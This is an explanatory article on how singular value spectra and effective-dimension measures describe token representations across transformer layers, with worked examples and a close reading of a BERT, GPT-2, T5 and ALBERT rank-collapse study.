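# Singular value spectra of token representations across the layers of initialised and pretrained transformers

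## What is the singular value spectrum of a token-representation matrix?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into small units called tokens and, at each layer, represents every token by a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Stacking the vectors of one text as rows gives a token-representation matrix, X. The singular value spectrum of X is a list of non-negative numbers, in descending order, that measures how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. When the first number is much larger than the others, most of X lies along a single direction, though the vectors may still extend slightly along the rest.

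Researchers compute these spectra for both randomly initialised and trained deep networks to find out whether token representations stay distinct or merge across layers. One direction can dominate in either kind of network, but for different reasons, and distinguishing the cases requires careful definitions.

### From a sentence to a matrix

A token can be a whole word or a piece of one (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). If the text "The cat sat" is split into three tokens, one per word, the network looks up each token's row in an embedding matrix, which has a row of d numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. These three rows form the first version of X, with N = 3 rows and d columns. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used d = 512. It also added a vector encoding the token's position to each row,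 because the design had no recurrence to carry word order.

Each layer then changes the rows in two steps, attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention computes a weighted average over tokens. For the token "sat", learned matrices turn its vector into a "query" and every token's vector into a "key" and a "value". The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the number of coordinates in the key, gives a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the weights are 0.2 on "The", 0.5 on "cat" and 0.3 on "sat", the output for "sat" is 0.2 times the value of "The", plus 0.5 times the value of "cat", plus 0.3 times its own value. Another learned matrix maps this average back to d coordinates. Several such units, called heads, run in parallel (eight in the original model), and their outputs are added together.

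The feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights for every token. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it, from 512 to 2,048 coordinates in the original transformer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to 512. The output for "cat" does not depend on the vector for "sat", so only attention moves information between tokens.

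Neither step replaces the vector it starts from. A skip connection adds the step's output to its input, so that, leaving normalisation aside, a layer computes

x ← x + Attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. The rows of X at a given layer are usually these vectors, so a 12-layer network yields 12 spectra for the same text, plus one for the embeddings.

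The remaining component is LayerNorm, which brings each token's vector to a standard size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) defines it as subtracting the mean of the vector's coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation, and then applying a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Many recent models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that rescales without subtracting the mean. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the sum after each skip connection, whereas modern models normalise the input to each block and leave the running vector unnormalised, so one token's running vector can grow far longer than its neighbours'.

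Transformers can be encoders, decoders or a combination of the two. In an encoder, the average for each token can include every token in the text. In a decoder, a mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so the vector for "cat" depends on "The" and "cat" but not on "sat". The average for the first token includes only that token. Google's BERT, released in 2018, is an encoder, OpenAI's GPT-2 is a decoder, and Google's T5 combines the two.

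The embedding table and all the other learned matrices consist of weights. Before training, these weights are random numbers, and the network is called initialised, or untrained. Training adjusts the weights over a large body of text to produce a pretrained network. Decoders learn by predicting each next token, while BERT learns mainly by filling in hidden tokens. An initialised and a pretrained network with the same architecture perform the same operations on "The cat sat", so any systematic difference between their spectra comes from how training changed the weights.

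### The singular value decomposition

Any matrix X with N rows and d columns splits into a sum of simple pieces:

X = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a unit vector of d numbers that gives a direction in representation space. Each uᵢ is a unit vector of N numbers, one per token, that gives a pattern over tokens. The product uᵢvᵢᵀ is an N × d matrix whose rows are each vᵢ multiplied by the corresponding entry of uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ sets the size of the piece σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's.

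The pattern over tokens is easy to overlook because most plots show only the σ's. For "The cat sat", u₁ = (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) would mean that all three tokens have equal components along v₁. If u₁ were (1, 0, 0), only "The" would have a component along v₁.

Equivalently, v₁ is the direction that gives the largest total when we square how far each token's vector reaches along it and add up the squares. That total is σ₁². Repeating the search among directions perpendicular to v₁ gives v₂ and σ₂², and so on. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of X, which is its squared size. The leading share, p₁ = σ₁²/Σσᵢ², is therefore the fraction of the squared size that lies along v₁. So if σ₁ is ten times σ₂, the first direction has a hundred times the squared size of the second.

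### Two tokens, by hand

With two tokens in two dimensions, the calculation takes a few lines. We form the 2×2 matrix XᵀX, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of X and whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors v.

If the first token is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1), the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long. XᵀX is then the identity matrix, so its eigenvalues and the singular values of X are all 1. Each of two perpendicular directions has half of the squared size, and no direction is the leading one because the singular values are equal.

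Now let the tokens be (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), about 11 degrees apart. The diagonal entries of XᵀX are 1² + 1² = 2 and 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the off-diagonal entries are 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The singular values are therefore √2 ≈ 1.41 and √0.02 ≈ 0.14. The leading direction v₁ is horizontal, along which the two tokens have the same coordinate, and v₂ is vertical, along which they differ. About 99% of the squared size lies along v₁.

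This second matrix still has rank 2. Rank is the number of non-zero singular values, which equals the number of linearly independent rows, and (1, −0.1) is not a multiple of (1, 0.1). Replacing 0.1 with 0.001 would push the leading share past 99.999%, but the rank would still be 2. The rank drops to 1 only when one row is an exact multiple of the other.

A different pair of tokens, (10, 0) and (0, 1), has the same leading share even though the two vectors are orthogonal.

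| Token vectors | Singular values | Leading share p₁ | Leading pattern u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 50% | none singled out |
| (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | 1.41 and 0.14 | 99% | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (10, 0) and (0, 1) | 10 and 1 | 99% | (1, 0) |

The two 99% entries are both exactly 100/101, but in one case the tokens point in almost the same direction, and in the other they are perpendicular and one is ten times longer. The singular values alone cannot distinguish these cases, but u₁ or a change of scale can. Scaling every vector to length 1, as a scaling-only LayerNorm does up to a constant, turns (10, 0) and (0, 1) into the perpendicular pair at the top of the table, while the nearly parallel pair stays at 99%. The spectrum of the running vectors may therefore differ greatly from that of their normalised copies.

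### How high the rank can go

The rank of X is at most the smaller of N and d, because N rows span at most N directions and vectors with d coordinates span at most d. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) fed 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia to BERT, whose vectors have 768 coordinates. Each excerpt gives a 128 × 768 matrix with at most 128 non-zero singular values, so "full rank" here means rank 128. The tokens of one excerpt therefore span at most a sixth of the 768 dimensions, however varied they are.

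Full rank is also easy to achieve. As long as there are no more vectors than dimensions, vectors drawn at random from a sphere are linearly independent with probability one, and even a tiny perturbation is enough to make dependent vectors independent. The sizes of the singular values are more informative, and several formulas summarise them as a single "effective dimension".

Some studies pool tokens from many texts into one tall matrix. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used activations from 5 million tokens per model, so the matrix's rank is at most d. A pooled spectrum describes how representations vary across a whole corpus, whereas the spectrum of a single excerpt describes how the tokens within one passage differ.

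### Principal components and centring

Many papers report their results in terms of principal component analysis (PCA), which Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe as creating new uncorrelated variables "that successively maximize variance". Variance measures spread around an average, so PCA first centres the data by subtracting the average token vector from every row of X. The principal components are the directions vᵢ in the singular value decomposition of the centred matrix, and the variance along each is proportional to σᵢ². For centred data, the leading share p₁ is the fraction of variance that the first principal component (PC1) explains.

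*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains the reason for subtracting the mean using a collection of galaxy images, each a row of 4,096 pixel values. Centring makes the components describe how individual galaxies differ from the average galaxy, which the leading direction would otherwise largely reproduce.

Centring the nearly parallel pair of tokens subtracts their average, (1, 0), and leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). The singular values are now 0.14 and 0, and the leading direction has changed from horizontal to vertical, because only the difference between the tokens remains. Centred rows also sum to zero, so the last row follows from the others, and there are always fewer nonzero singular values than tokens. For 128 tokens in 768 dimensions, the maximum number drops from 128 to 127.

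Authors differ on whether to centre X, and the choice can change the result. Delisle and Tan centre it, while Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, compute p₁ from the singular values of the uncentred X. Wu and colleagues also take singular values from the uncentred X, but their main measure of whether tokens are merging, μ(X), is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the centred matrix. μ(X) is 1 for the perpendicular pair of unit vectors, 0.14 for the nearly parallel pair, and zero only when all token vectors are identical.

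Centring in PCA and centring in LayerNorm are different operations. PCA centring subtracts from each column of X its mean over tokens, while LayerNorm subtracts from each token's vector the mean of that vector's coordinates.

### Weight matrices and attention matrices have spectra of their own

Papers also report singular values for other matrices in a transformer, including weight matrices and attention matrices. Weight matrices are fixed once training ends, whatever the text. Each head in each layer also has an N × N attention matrix, which depends on the text and whose entries are the averaging weights. Elhage and colleagues explain that the attention matrix multiplies X on the token side and mixes the tokens, while the weight matrices multiply X on the coordinate side and act on each vector independently.

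A model's weight matrices and token representations can have very different spectra. The 2026 paper *Learning to Read Out* applied PCA to the unembedding matrix, which converts a final vector into scores for the next token. In the larger Pythia and OLMo models it examined, the first 512 components together explained between 26% and 41% of the variance at the end of training. The paper also studied Pythia-6.9B, for which Delisle and Tan found that PC1 alone explained 95.7% of the variance in token representations halfway through the model's layers. Weight spectra do not always decay slowly, however. Elhage and colleagues saw the spectra of embedding and unembedding weights decay quickly in wide models.

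In a two-token decoder from Wu and colleagues, the query and key weights are set to zero, so each token gives equal weight to every token it is permitted to attend to. The attention matrix then has rows (1, 0) and (½, ½). Its singular values are about 1.14 and 0.44 whatever the two token vectors are, whereas the spectrum of X depends entirely on those vectors. The word "entropy" can also cause confusion, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report one entropy computed from the singular values of X, which is low when X is concentrated on few directions, and another computed from the rows of attention matrices, which is low when attention is concentrated on few tokens.

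## How is effective dimension read from a spectrum?

Researchers compare the spectra of different layers or networks by reducing each spectrum to one or two numbers. At least seven formulas exist for this, and they can give "effective dimensions" as far apart as 2 and 113 for the same matrix.

Most of them start from the shares

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

the fraction of X's squared size along each singular direction. Many papers write λᵢ for σᵢ², the eigenvalues of XᵀX. The shares add up to one, so formulas for probability distributions apply to them. The largest is the leading share, p₁, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call the anisotropy.

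### Rank and the smallest singular value

The exact rank of a matrix is its number of non-zero singular values, but rounding on a computer turns true zeros into tiny positive numbers, so software counts only values above a cut-off. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), a paper on judging image models without labelled data, gives a common rule for numbers stored in 32 bits, which counts a singular value if it exceeds the product of σ₁, the length of the matrix's longer side and about 10⁻⁷. Under this rule, 128 unit vectors in 768 dimensions that all have the same pairwise cosine keep rank 128 until that cosine comes within a millionth of 1.

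Exact repetition does limit rank. In a model that adds no position vector to the embeddings, every "the" in a text has the same row in X before the first layer, so the rank of X there cannot exceed the number of distinct tokens.

The smallest singular value, σ_N for a text of N ≤ d tokens, measures how close X is to losing rank. In a 128-token text, two nearly identical tokens are enough to push it close to zero, however varied the other 126 are. Halving every vector also halves σ_N, so the ratio σ_N/σ₁, which doesn't depend on scale, is often more useful. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, list further objections to using one small singular value as a substitute for rank. Noise changes it easily, it ignores the rest of the spectrum, and the analyst has to know in advance which singular value to use. In their test, which involved locating two sources from noisy measurements,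 the smallest singular value gave almost no information about the right answer, while their entropy-based measure still identified it.

### Stable rank, participation ratio and entropy

The stable rank is the total squared size divided by the largest squared singular value:

stable rank = Σσᵢ²/σ₁² = 1/p₁.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, apply the stable rank to the activations that enter each weight matrix. It contains the same information as the leading share and does not depend on how the rest of the spectrum is divided. For example, four directions with squared singular values 2, 2, 0, 0 have a stable rank of 2, and so do four with 2, 1, 1, 0, although three of those are nonzero. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, uses a comparison of this kind to argue that the measure is too insensitive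 for most purposes. That criticism is fair when the aim is to find how many dimensions a questionnaire has, but the stable rank is the right measure of whether one direction dominates.

The participation ratio uses every share but gives large ones more weight:

participation ratio = (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴ = 1/Σpᵢ².

The participation ratio equals n if n of the squared singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Lowering one of those n values, but not to zero, gives a ratio between n − 1 and n, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the participation ratio as a "softer" lower bound on the rank. For squared singular values of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the ratio is 16/6, or about 2.7.

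The entropy-based effective rank is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares:

effective rank = exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

With n equal shares, H is ln n, so its exponential is n. The spectrum 2, 1, 1, 0 gives about 2.8, slightly more than the participation ratio, because entropy discounts small shares less heavily. Papers also report H without the exponential, in nats or bits, or divide it by its maximum to get a number between 0 and 1.

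All of these belong to one family. Smirnov, Kononov and colleagues (2026), in *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure*, write it as

(Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)),

where the order α sets how strongly the formula favours large shares. Order 0 gives the exact rank. As α approaches 1 the formula becomes exp(H), at 2 it is the participation ratio, and as α grows without limit it approaches the stable rank. Raising α never raises the result, so for any matrix

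stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ exp(H) ≤ rank.

Ecologists use the same family to express a habitat's diversity as an effective number of species, with pᵢ as each species' share. A wood can contain more than two species and still have an effective number of two. Similarly, a matrix with an effective dimension of 2 need not lie close to a plane, though the measure is commonly misread that way. Del Giudice gives the example of an ellipsoid that is long in one direction and equally thin in the other two, which can have an effective dimension of exactly 2 without resembling a flat disc.

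### From cosine similarity to the spectrum

Many papers on token representations report the average cosine similarity between tokens instead of a spectrum. When all token vectors have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine similarity ρ, ρ determines the whole spectrum.

The N × N matrix XXᵀ holds the dot products between tokens, and its eigenvalues are also the squared singular values of X. For unit vectors the dot products are cosines, so XXᵀ has 1 on the diagonal and ρ everywhere else. Multiply it by the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Each entry of the result is 1 + (N−1)ρ, so this vector is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. Now multiply it by (1, −1, 0, …, 0). The result is (1−ρ, −(1−ρ), 0, …, 0), which is 1−ρ times the vector we started with. The same holds for every vector whose entries sum to zero, and there are N−1 independent ones. The squared singular values are therefore

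1 + (N−1)ρ, once, and 1 − ρ, N−1 times.

They add up to N, and dividing the largest by N gives the leading share (for ρ ≥ 0):

p₁ = ρ + (1−ρ)/N.

The nearly parallel tokens (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have cosine 0.980, so the formula gives 0.980 + 0.020/2 = 0.990, which matches the 99% found by hand earlier.

One simple way to build such tokens is to give each a component of length √ρ along a direction that all tokens share and a component of length √(1−ρ) along a direction of its own. The shared direction then holds a fraction ρ of the total squared size. The small extra term (1−ρ)/N appears because v₁ tilts slightly from the shared direction towards the average of the tokens' own directions.

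Real tokens have unequal cosines, and then the average cosine gives only a lower bound. For unit vectors with average pairwise cosine ρ̄, the leading share is at least ρ̄ + (1−ρ̄)/N, but it can be far larger. If 64 tokens equal some vector v and the other 64 equal −v, the average cosine is about −0.008, which suggests an even spread, yet all of X lies along one direction and p₁ is 100%. Squaring the cosines removes this blind spot. A result that Smirnov and colleagues prove for correlations between coordinates holds for unit-length tokens by the same algebra:

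participation ratio = N / (1 + (N−1) × average squared cosine).

For v and −v, every squared cosine is 1, so the participation ratio is 1. Neither formula holds when the tokens have unequal lengths. For example, the tokens (10, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0 but a leading share of 99%.

### One matrix, seven numbers

With N = 128 and ρ = 0.5, any two tokens are 60 degrees apart. One squared singular value is 64.5 and the other 127 are 0.5, so the singular values are 8.03 once and 0.71 for the rest.

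| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of σᵢ > 0 | 128 |
| Smallest singular value | σ_N | 0.71 |
| Leading share | σ₁²/Σσᵢ² | 50.4% |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁² | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴ | 3.9 |
| Exponential of entropy, weights σᵢ² | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ) | 22 |
| Exponential of entropy, weights σᵢ | as above, with σᵢ/Σσⱼ for pᵢ | 113 |

All of these values are correct. In the ecologists' terms, the spectrum is like a wood where half the trees are oaks and 127 rare species share the other half equally. The oaks' share alone determines the stable rank of 2, while the rank of 128 counts every species.

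The participation ratio and the entropy measure often give similar effective dimensions for spectra that fall off smoothly, and *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) concludes that they "provide similar characterizations". Here they differ by a factor of nearly six because one large singular value is followed by a long tail of small ones, a pattern common in transformers. Entropy is more sensitive to the tail, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes the same cause when comparing the diversity of language models' answers.

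The tail also makes the entropy measure depend on the length of the text. If the cosine stays at 0.5 and the number of tokens grows from 128 to 512, the stable rank stays at 2.0 and the participation ratio rises only from 3.9 to 4.0, but exp(H) doubles from 22 to 45. A short prompt and a long one can therefore differ in entropy even when their geometry is the same.

Although the effective rank is 22, the top 22 singular directions hold only 59% of the squared size. It takes 103 directions to reach 90%, a common threshold for choosing how many principal components to keep.

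Matrices with the same leading share p₁ can also have very different effective ranks, exp(H). Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues derive an upper bound on the entropy H from p₁, which a matrix reaches when all the other directions have equal shares. The 60-degree tokens meet this condition exactly, so their effective rank of 22 is the highest possible for a 128-token matrix with a leading share of 50.4%. If a single second direction held the remaining 49.6%, the effective rank would be 2.0.

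Centring the tokens also changes these measures. The leading pattern u₁ in this example gives every token the same weight, so v₁ points along the average token. Subtracting the average removes that component and leaves 127 equal singular values, which means the centred tokens are spread as evenly as 128 tokens can be. The leading direction's share of the squared size drops from 50.4% to 0.8%, and the stable rank, the participation ratio and both entropy measures all become 127. Both the centred and uncentred values are correct, but a reader can't interpret a paper's number without knowing which was used. The study of answer diversity centres its embeddings to measure the shape of the spread without the shared mean.

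### Weights of σ or σ²

The values 22 and 113 in the table differ because the first weights directions by σᵢ² and the second by σᵢ, a choice that papers often mention only in passing. Roy and Vetterli defined the effective rank with the unsquared weights, σᵢ/Σσⱼ. Squaring gives large values more weight. Among the 60-degree tokens, the leading direction accounts for 50.4% of the sum of the σᵢ² but only 8.2% of the sum of the σᵢ, so it hardly affects the result when the weights are unsquared.

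Garrido and colleagues add a tiny constant to each of Roy and Vetterli's weights for numerical stability and call the measure RankMe. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also uses the name RankMe, but its weights are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of centred features. These eigenvalues, written σᵢ in the paper, correspond to squared singular values of the centred data matrix, so this RankMe follows the convention that squares the singular values.

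The mix-up arises because Roy and Vetterli's formula applies to any matrix. Applying it to X gives weights proportional to σ, while applying it to the covariance matrix gives weights proportional to σ². Both results are Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, but of different matrices. Their worked example uses a 4 × 4 matrix of correlations, whose singular values are its eigenvalues, and Del Giudice's tutorial also credits them with the eigenvalue version.

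| Source | Weights, in singular values of the data matrix | Centred in the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and Vetterli | σ | no |
| Garrido and colleagues | σ, plus a tiny constant | no |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | σ² | no |
| Li and colleagues | σ² | yes |
| Smirnov and colleagues | σ² | yes |

Weights of σ never give a smaller effective rank than weights of σ². *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which compares the layers of language models using entropy with weights of σ², states a theorem with this inequality reversed. The 60-degree tokens are a counterexample, because their effective rank with weights of σ is 113 and the theorem allows at most 22. The proof assumes that the σᵢ and their squares both sum to one, which is possible only if a single σᵢ is non-zero. The entropies measured in the paper do not depend on the theorem.

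Stable rank has the same ambiguity. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026), a study of vision transformers, computes it from the covariance matrix, as Σλᵢ²/λ₁². This formula gives 1.01 when applied to XᵀX for the 60-degree tokens, whereas the stable rank of X is 1.98. A reader who mistook 1.01 for the stable rank of X would conclude that almost nothing lies outside the leading direction, when half of the squared size does.

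### The decay exponent

Another way to summarise a spectrum is by how fast it falls. If the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix follow a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), plotting them against their position i on log-log axes gives a straight line of slope −α. Li and colleagues estimate this exponent, α_ReQ, alongside their effective rank. It is unrelated to the order α above. An exponent of 0 means a flat spectrum, and a larger one means that more of the variance lies in the first few directions. With 128 eigenvalues, the first direction holds 18% of the variance when α = 1 and 61% when α = 2. The exponent for the singular values σᵢ is half that for the eigenvalues, so it needs doubling before comparison.

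The exponent is easier to compare across models of different widths than an effective rank, whose maximum rises with the number of coordinates. But it describes a spectrum well only if the spectrum is roughly a power law. The 60-degree tokens, for example, have one large eigenvalue and 127 equal ones. A fit that leaves out the first eigenvalue gives an exponent of 0, as if the spectrum were flat, and a fit that includes it gives a positive exponent that describes neither the large eigenvalue nor the equal ones. Garrido and colleagues similarly object that the assumptions behind the exponent fail when representations collapse into fewer dimensions, which is often what the analyst wants to detect.

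### What pure noise looks like

Random vectors do not produce a flat spectrum, even when the process that generates them favours no direction. For an N × d matrix of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result in the theory of large random matrices, predicts that the singular values spread out between √d − √N and √d + √N. For a 128 × 768 matrix, this range is 27.7 ± 11.3, or about 16.4 to 39.0, so the largest singular value is more than twice the smallest.

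The leading share is 39.0² divided by 128 × 768, about 1.5%. A flat spectrum would give 1/128, or 0.8%. The share is higher because random vectors are only approximately perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.04 in size. The 128 tokens form 8,128 pairs, and v₁ is the direction along which these small chance overlaps add up to the most. Kritchman and Nadler (2008) describe the resulting difficulty in chemical data, where an analyst has to distinguish small eigenvalues that reflect a signal from large ones that reflect only noise.

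Comparing the noise matrix with the 60-degree tokens shows how well each measure detects a dominant direction. The stable rank is about 65 for noise and 2.0 for the 60-degree tokens. The participation ratio is about 110 for noise and 3.9 for the tokens, and the entropy measure with weights of σ² is about 118 for noise and 22 for the tokens. With weights of σ, the entropy measure is about 125 for noise and 113 for the tokens, so an analyst who plotted only that version could easily miss that one direction accounts for about half of the tokens' squared size.

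A high effective dimension does not by itself indicate rich content. Smirnov and colleagues prove that adding uncorrelated noise of equal strength to every coordinate raises the expected covariance eigenvalues by the same amount, which flattens the spectrum and pushes the entropy measure towards its maximum. Garrido and colleagues likewise advise using RankMe only to compare different runs of the same training method.

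The baseline depends on the shape of the matrix. Del Giudice explains that the eigenvalues of a sample are more spread out than those of the population, and that the effective dimension tends to be lower the smaller the sample is. The leading share rises from 1.5% with 128 random tokens to 2.6% with 64. Delisle and Tan computed their layer-by-layer variances for Pythia-160M, which also has 768 coordinates, from 65,705 activations pooled over 88 articles. Independent noise in a matrix of that shape would have a leading share of 0.16%. A share of 2% would therefore be close to the noise level in a single 128-token excerpt but about twelve times the noise level in the pooled matrix.

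The pooled baseline also assumes that the rows are independent, but repeated words violate this assumption. If every row of an uncentred matrix has length 1 and 5% of the rows are the same vector, the leading share is at least 5%, even before attention mixes the tokens.

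## What did the comparison of initialised and pretrained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT find?

Wu and colleagues plotted all the singular values of X at every layer of four transformers. They reported that, both before and after training, X has full rank and one singular value is usually far larger than the rest. The published plots show only initialised networks, so it is harder to say how much the pretrained ones differ.

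### Two versions of one experiment

The four models are BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that uses the same weights in all its layers. The pretrained versions have 768 coordinates per token, and the plots cover 12 layers. Wu and colleagues took 3,000 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia. For each layer of the pretrained models, they computed the rank of X, its smallest singular value, and the absolute cosine similarity between pairs of tokens, and averaged each over the excerpts.

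The full spectra are plotted for three of the 3,000 excerpts, picked at random. Each model has one panel per excerpt, showing the spectrum at every layer from 0 (the embeddings) to 12. The twelve panels contain 156 spectra, or nearly 20,000 singular values if every excerpt has 128 tokens.

Wu and colleagues released the paper in May 2024 and revised it in November, increasing the number of excerpts from 32 to 3,000. In the May version, they describe the full spectra as those of initialised and pretrained models, and write that in both kinds one component is "much more dominant than the rest". In the November version, they describe the same figure as showing initialised models, and all twelve panels are labelled "initialized". The caption still mentions both kinds, which is probably left over from May.

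The published figure has no pretrained spectrum to compare with an initialised one, and neither version of the paper describes a difference between initialised and pretrained spectra. Anyone who cites the figure as a comparison of spectra before and after pretraining is relying on one sentence in the May text.

### The initialised spectra

The panels come without a table of the largest singular value's share, but BERT's architecture allows a rough estimate. BERT applies LayerNorm at the end of every layer, and before training the learned scale is 1 and the learned shift is 0, so every token vector has length √768, about 27.7. The squared singular values of a 128-token matrix therefore sum to 128 × 768 = 98,304. The largest singular value cannot exceed the square root of that, about 314, and would reach it only if all the token vectors lay along a single line through the origin.

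The labels on BERT's vertical axis stop at 200. The axes of some other models change from excerpt to excerpt, which suggests that the plotting software fitted them to the data, so BERT's largest singular value probably peaks somewhere near 200. A σ₁ of exactly 200 would give

p₁ = 200² / 98,304 ≈ 41%.

The other 127 singular values would then have a root mean square of about 21, roughly a tenth of σ₁. A pure noise matrix of the same shape has a leading share of only 1.5%, so σ₁'s dominance in BERT's panels is far too strong to come from chance overlaps.

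GPT-2 and T5 don't normalise the running vector after each layer, so its length can change with depth, and the heights of their plots can't be converted into shares in this way. GPT-2's axis labels stop at 60 or 70 and T5's at 800, but longer vectors alone could explain the difference, so T5's spectrum isn't necessarily more concentrated than GPT-2's.

The axis labels on ALBERT's panels go up to between 600 and 800, which is puzzling. ALBERT also normalises at the end of each layer, so the same ceiling of about 314 should apply to 128 tokens with 768 coordinates. The untrained ALBERT may have been wider than the pretrained one. The software library that Wu and colleagues used has a default ALBERT configuration with 4,096 coordinates, which would raise the ceiling to about 724, or a little more for a longer token sequence. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't give the dimensions of its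 untrained models, but it is a reason not to compare the ALBERT panels with results for the pretrained 768-coordinate model.

The evidence about the small singular values of initialised networks is also weaker than it first appears. Wu and colleagues write that these values are "never close to zero" and cite their plot of smallest singular values, but that plot covers only pretrained models. The panels for initialised models use a linear axis from 0 to 800, on which a singular value of 1 looks the same as zero. The paper's tests of individual components, covered in a later section, provide other evidence on what keeps these values away from zero.

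### Cosines before the first layer

One of Wu and colleagues' theorems on rank collapse assumes that no pair of tokens starts with a negative cosine similarity. To check this, they also plotted the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens in the initial embeddings of untrained models, using three randomly chosen excerpts. The assumption held for BERT and ALBERT in all three excerpts.

The likely reason is that BERT and ALBERT embed each token as the sum of a word vector, a position vector and a segment vector, and every token in a single passage has the same segment vector. Before training, the three vectors are random, about the same length and nearly perpendicular to one another, so the shared segment vector gives the embeddings of two different words a cosine of about 1/3. GPT-2 adds only word and position vectors, and T5 starts from the word vector alone.

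| Untrained model | Vectors added at layer 0 | Expected cosine, different words | Expected cosine, same word repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ALBERT | word, position, segment | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | word, position | 0 | 0.5 |
| T5 | word | 0 | 1 |

These expected values fit the plots. BERT's cosine axis starts at 0.2 in all three excerpts, while T5's starts at −0.2, as expected if most pairs scatter around zero.

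With a cosine of 1/3 between all pairs, the formula p₁ = ρ + (1−ρ)/N gives a leading share of 34%. In BERT this corresponds to a σ₁ of about 182, which is close to the top of the plotted range even before any attention is applied. A good part of the dominant singular value in the BERT panels may therefore come from the segment vector. GPT-2 and T5 have no segment vector, so a dominant component in their later layers needs another explanation.

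Centring would remove most of this effect. Apart from the effect of repeated words, BERT's leading share at layer 0 would drop from 34% to nearly the level of noise. Wu and colleagues call the dominant direction a "principal component" but don't mention centring. They also don't report the leading pattern over tokens, u₁, which would show whether a layer's large singular value comes from a direction that all tokens share or from a few unusually long vectors.

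### The pretrained averages

The evidence for trained networks is broader but less detailed, since it consists of averages over 3,000 excerpts instead of full spectra. Wu and colleagues found that all four models "effectively preserve the full rank" of the token representations from layer to layer. The smallest singular values stayed well above zero, but the tokens seemed to gradually concentrate in a narrow region, judging by their absolute cosines.

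T5 must be a partial exception at layer 0. It adds no position vector, so any excerpt that repeats a token has less than full rank there. The rank plot is compatible with this, since its axis runs from 50% to 100% of full rank. The plot of smallest singular values doesn't show the embeddings, because its logarithmic layer axis cannot include layer 0.

Averaging the smallest singular value also hides variation between excerpts. If it were 2 for half the excerpts and 0.001 for the other half, the average would be about 1, which would look well above zero on a logarithmic scale. The rank curve is a useful but lenient check for this. For a 128 × 768 matrix with σ₁ = 800, any singular value above roughly 0.07 counts as non-zero under the usual 32-bit cut-off, even though a direction at that level has less than a hundred-millionth of the leading direction's squared size.

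The cosines are more informative about concentration. Their axis is labelled from 0.2 to 0.8, whereas random vectors in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. Taking absolute values also prevents positive and negative cosines from cancelling out, which can happen in an ordinary average.

An average absolute cosine also sets a minimum for the leading share. The average of the squared cosines is at least the square of the average absolute cosine, c, and for any matrix p₁ is at least Σpᵢ². Combining these with the earlier formula for the participation ratio gives, for tokens scaled to equal length,

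p₁ ≥ (1 + (N−1)c²) / N.

With 128 tokens, the leading share is at least 5% when c = 0.2 and at least 64% when c = 0.8. If all the cosines are positive, the minimum at c = 0.8 is 80%. These minimums apply only to the normalised copies of the tokens, not to the running vectors of GPT-2 or T5.

### Why full rank and a narrow region are compatible

Rank and cosine similarity depend on different parts of the spectrum. Suppose that 128 tokens each have length 27.7, as in an untrained BERT, and that every pair has a cosine of 0.8. The equal-cosine formula then gives 281 for the largest singular value and 12.4 for each of the other 127, so the leading share is 80% but the rank is still 128.

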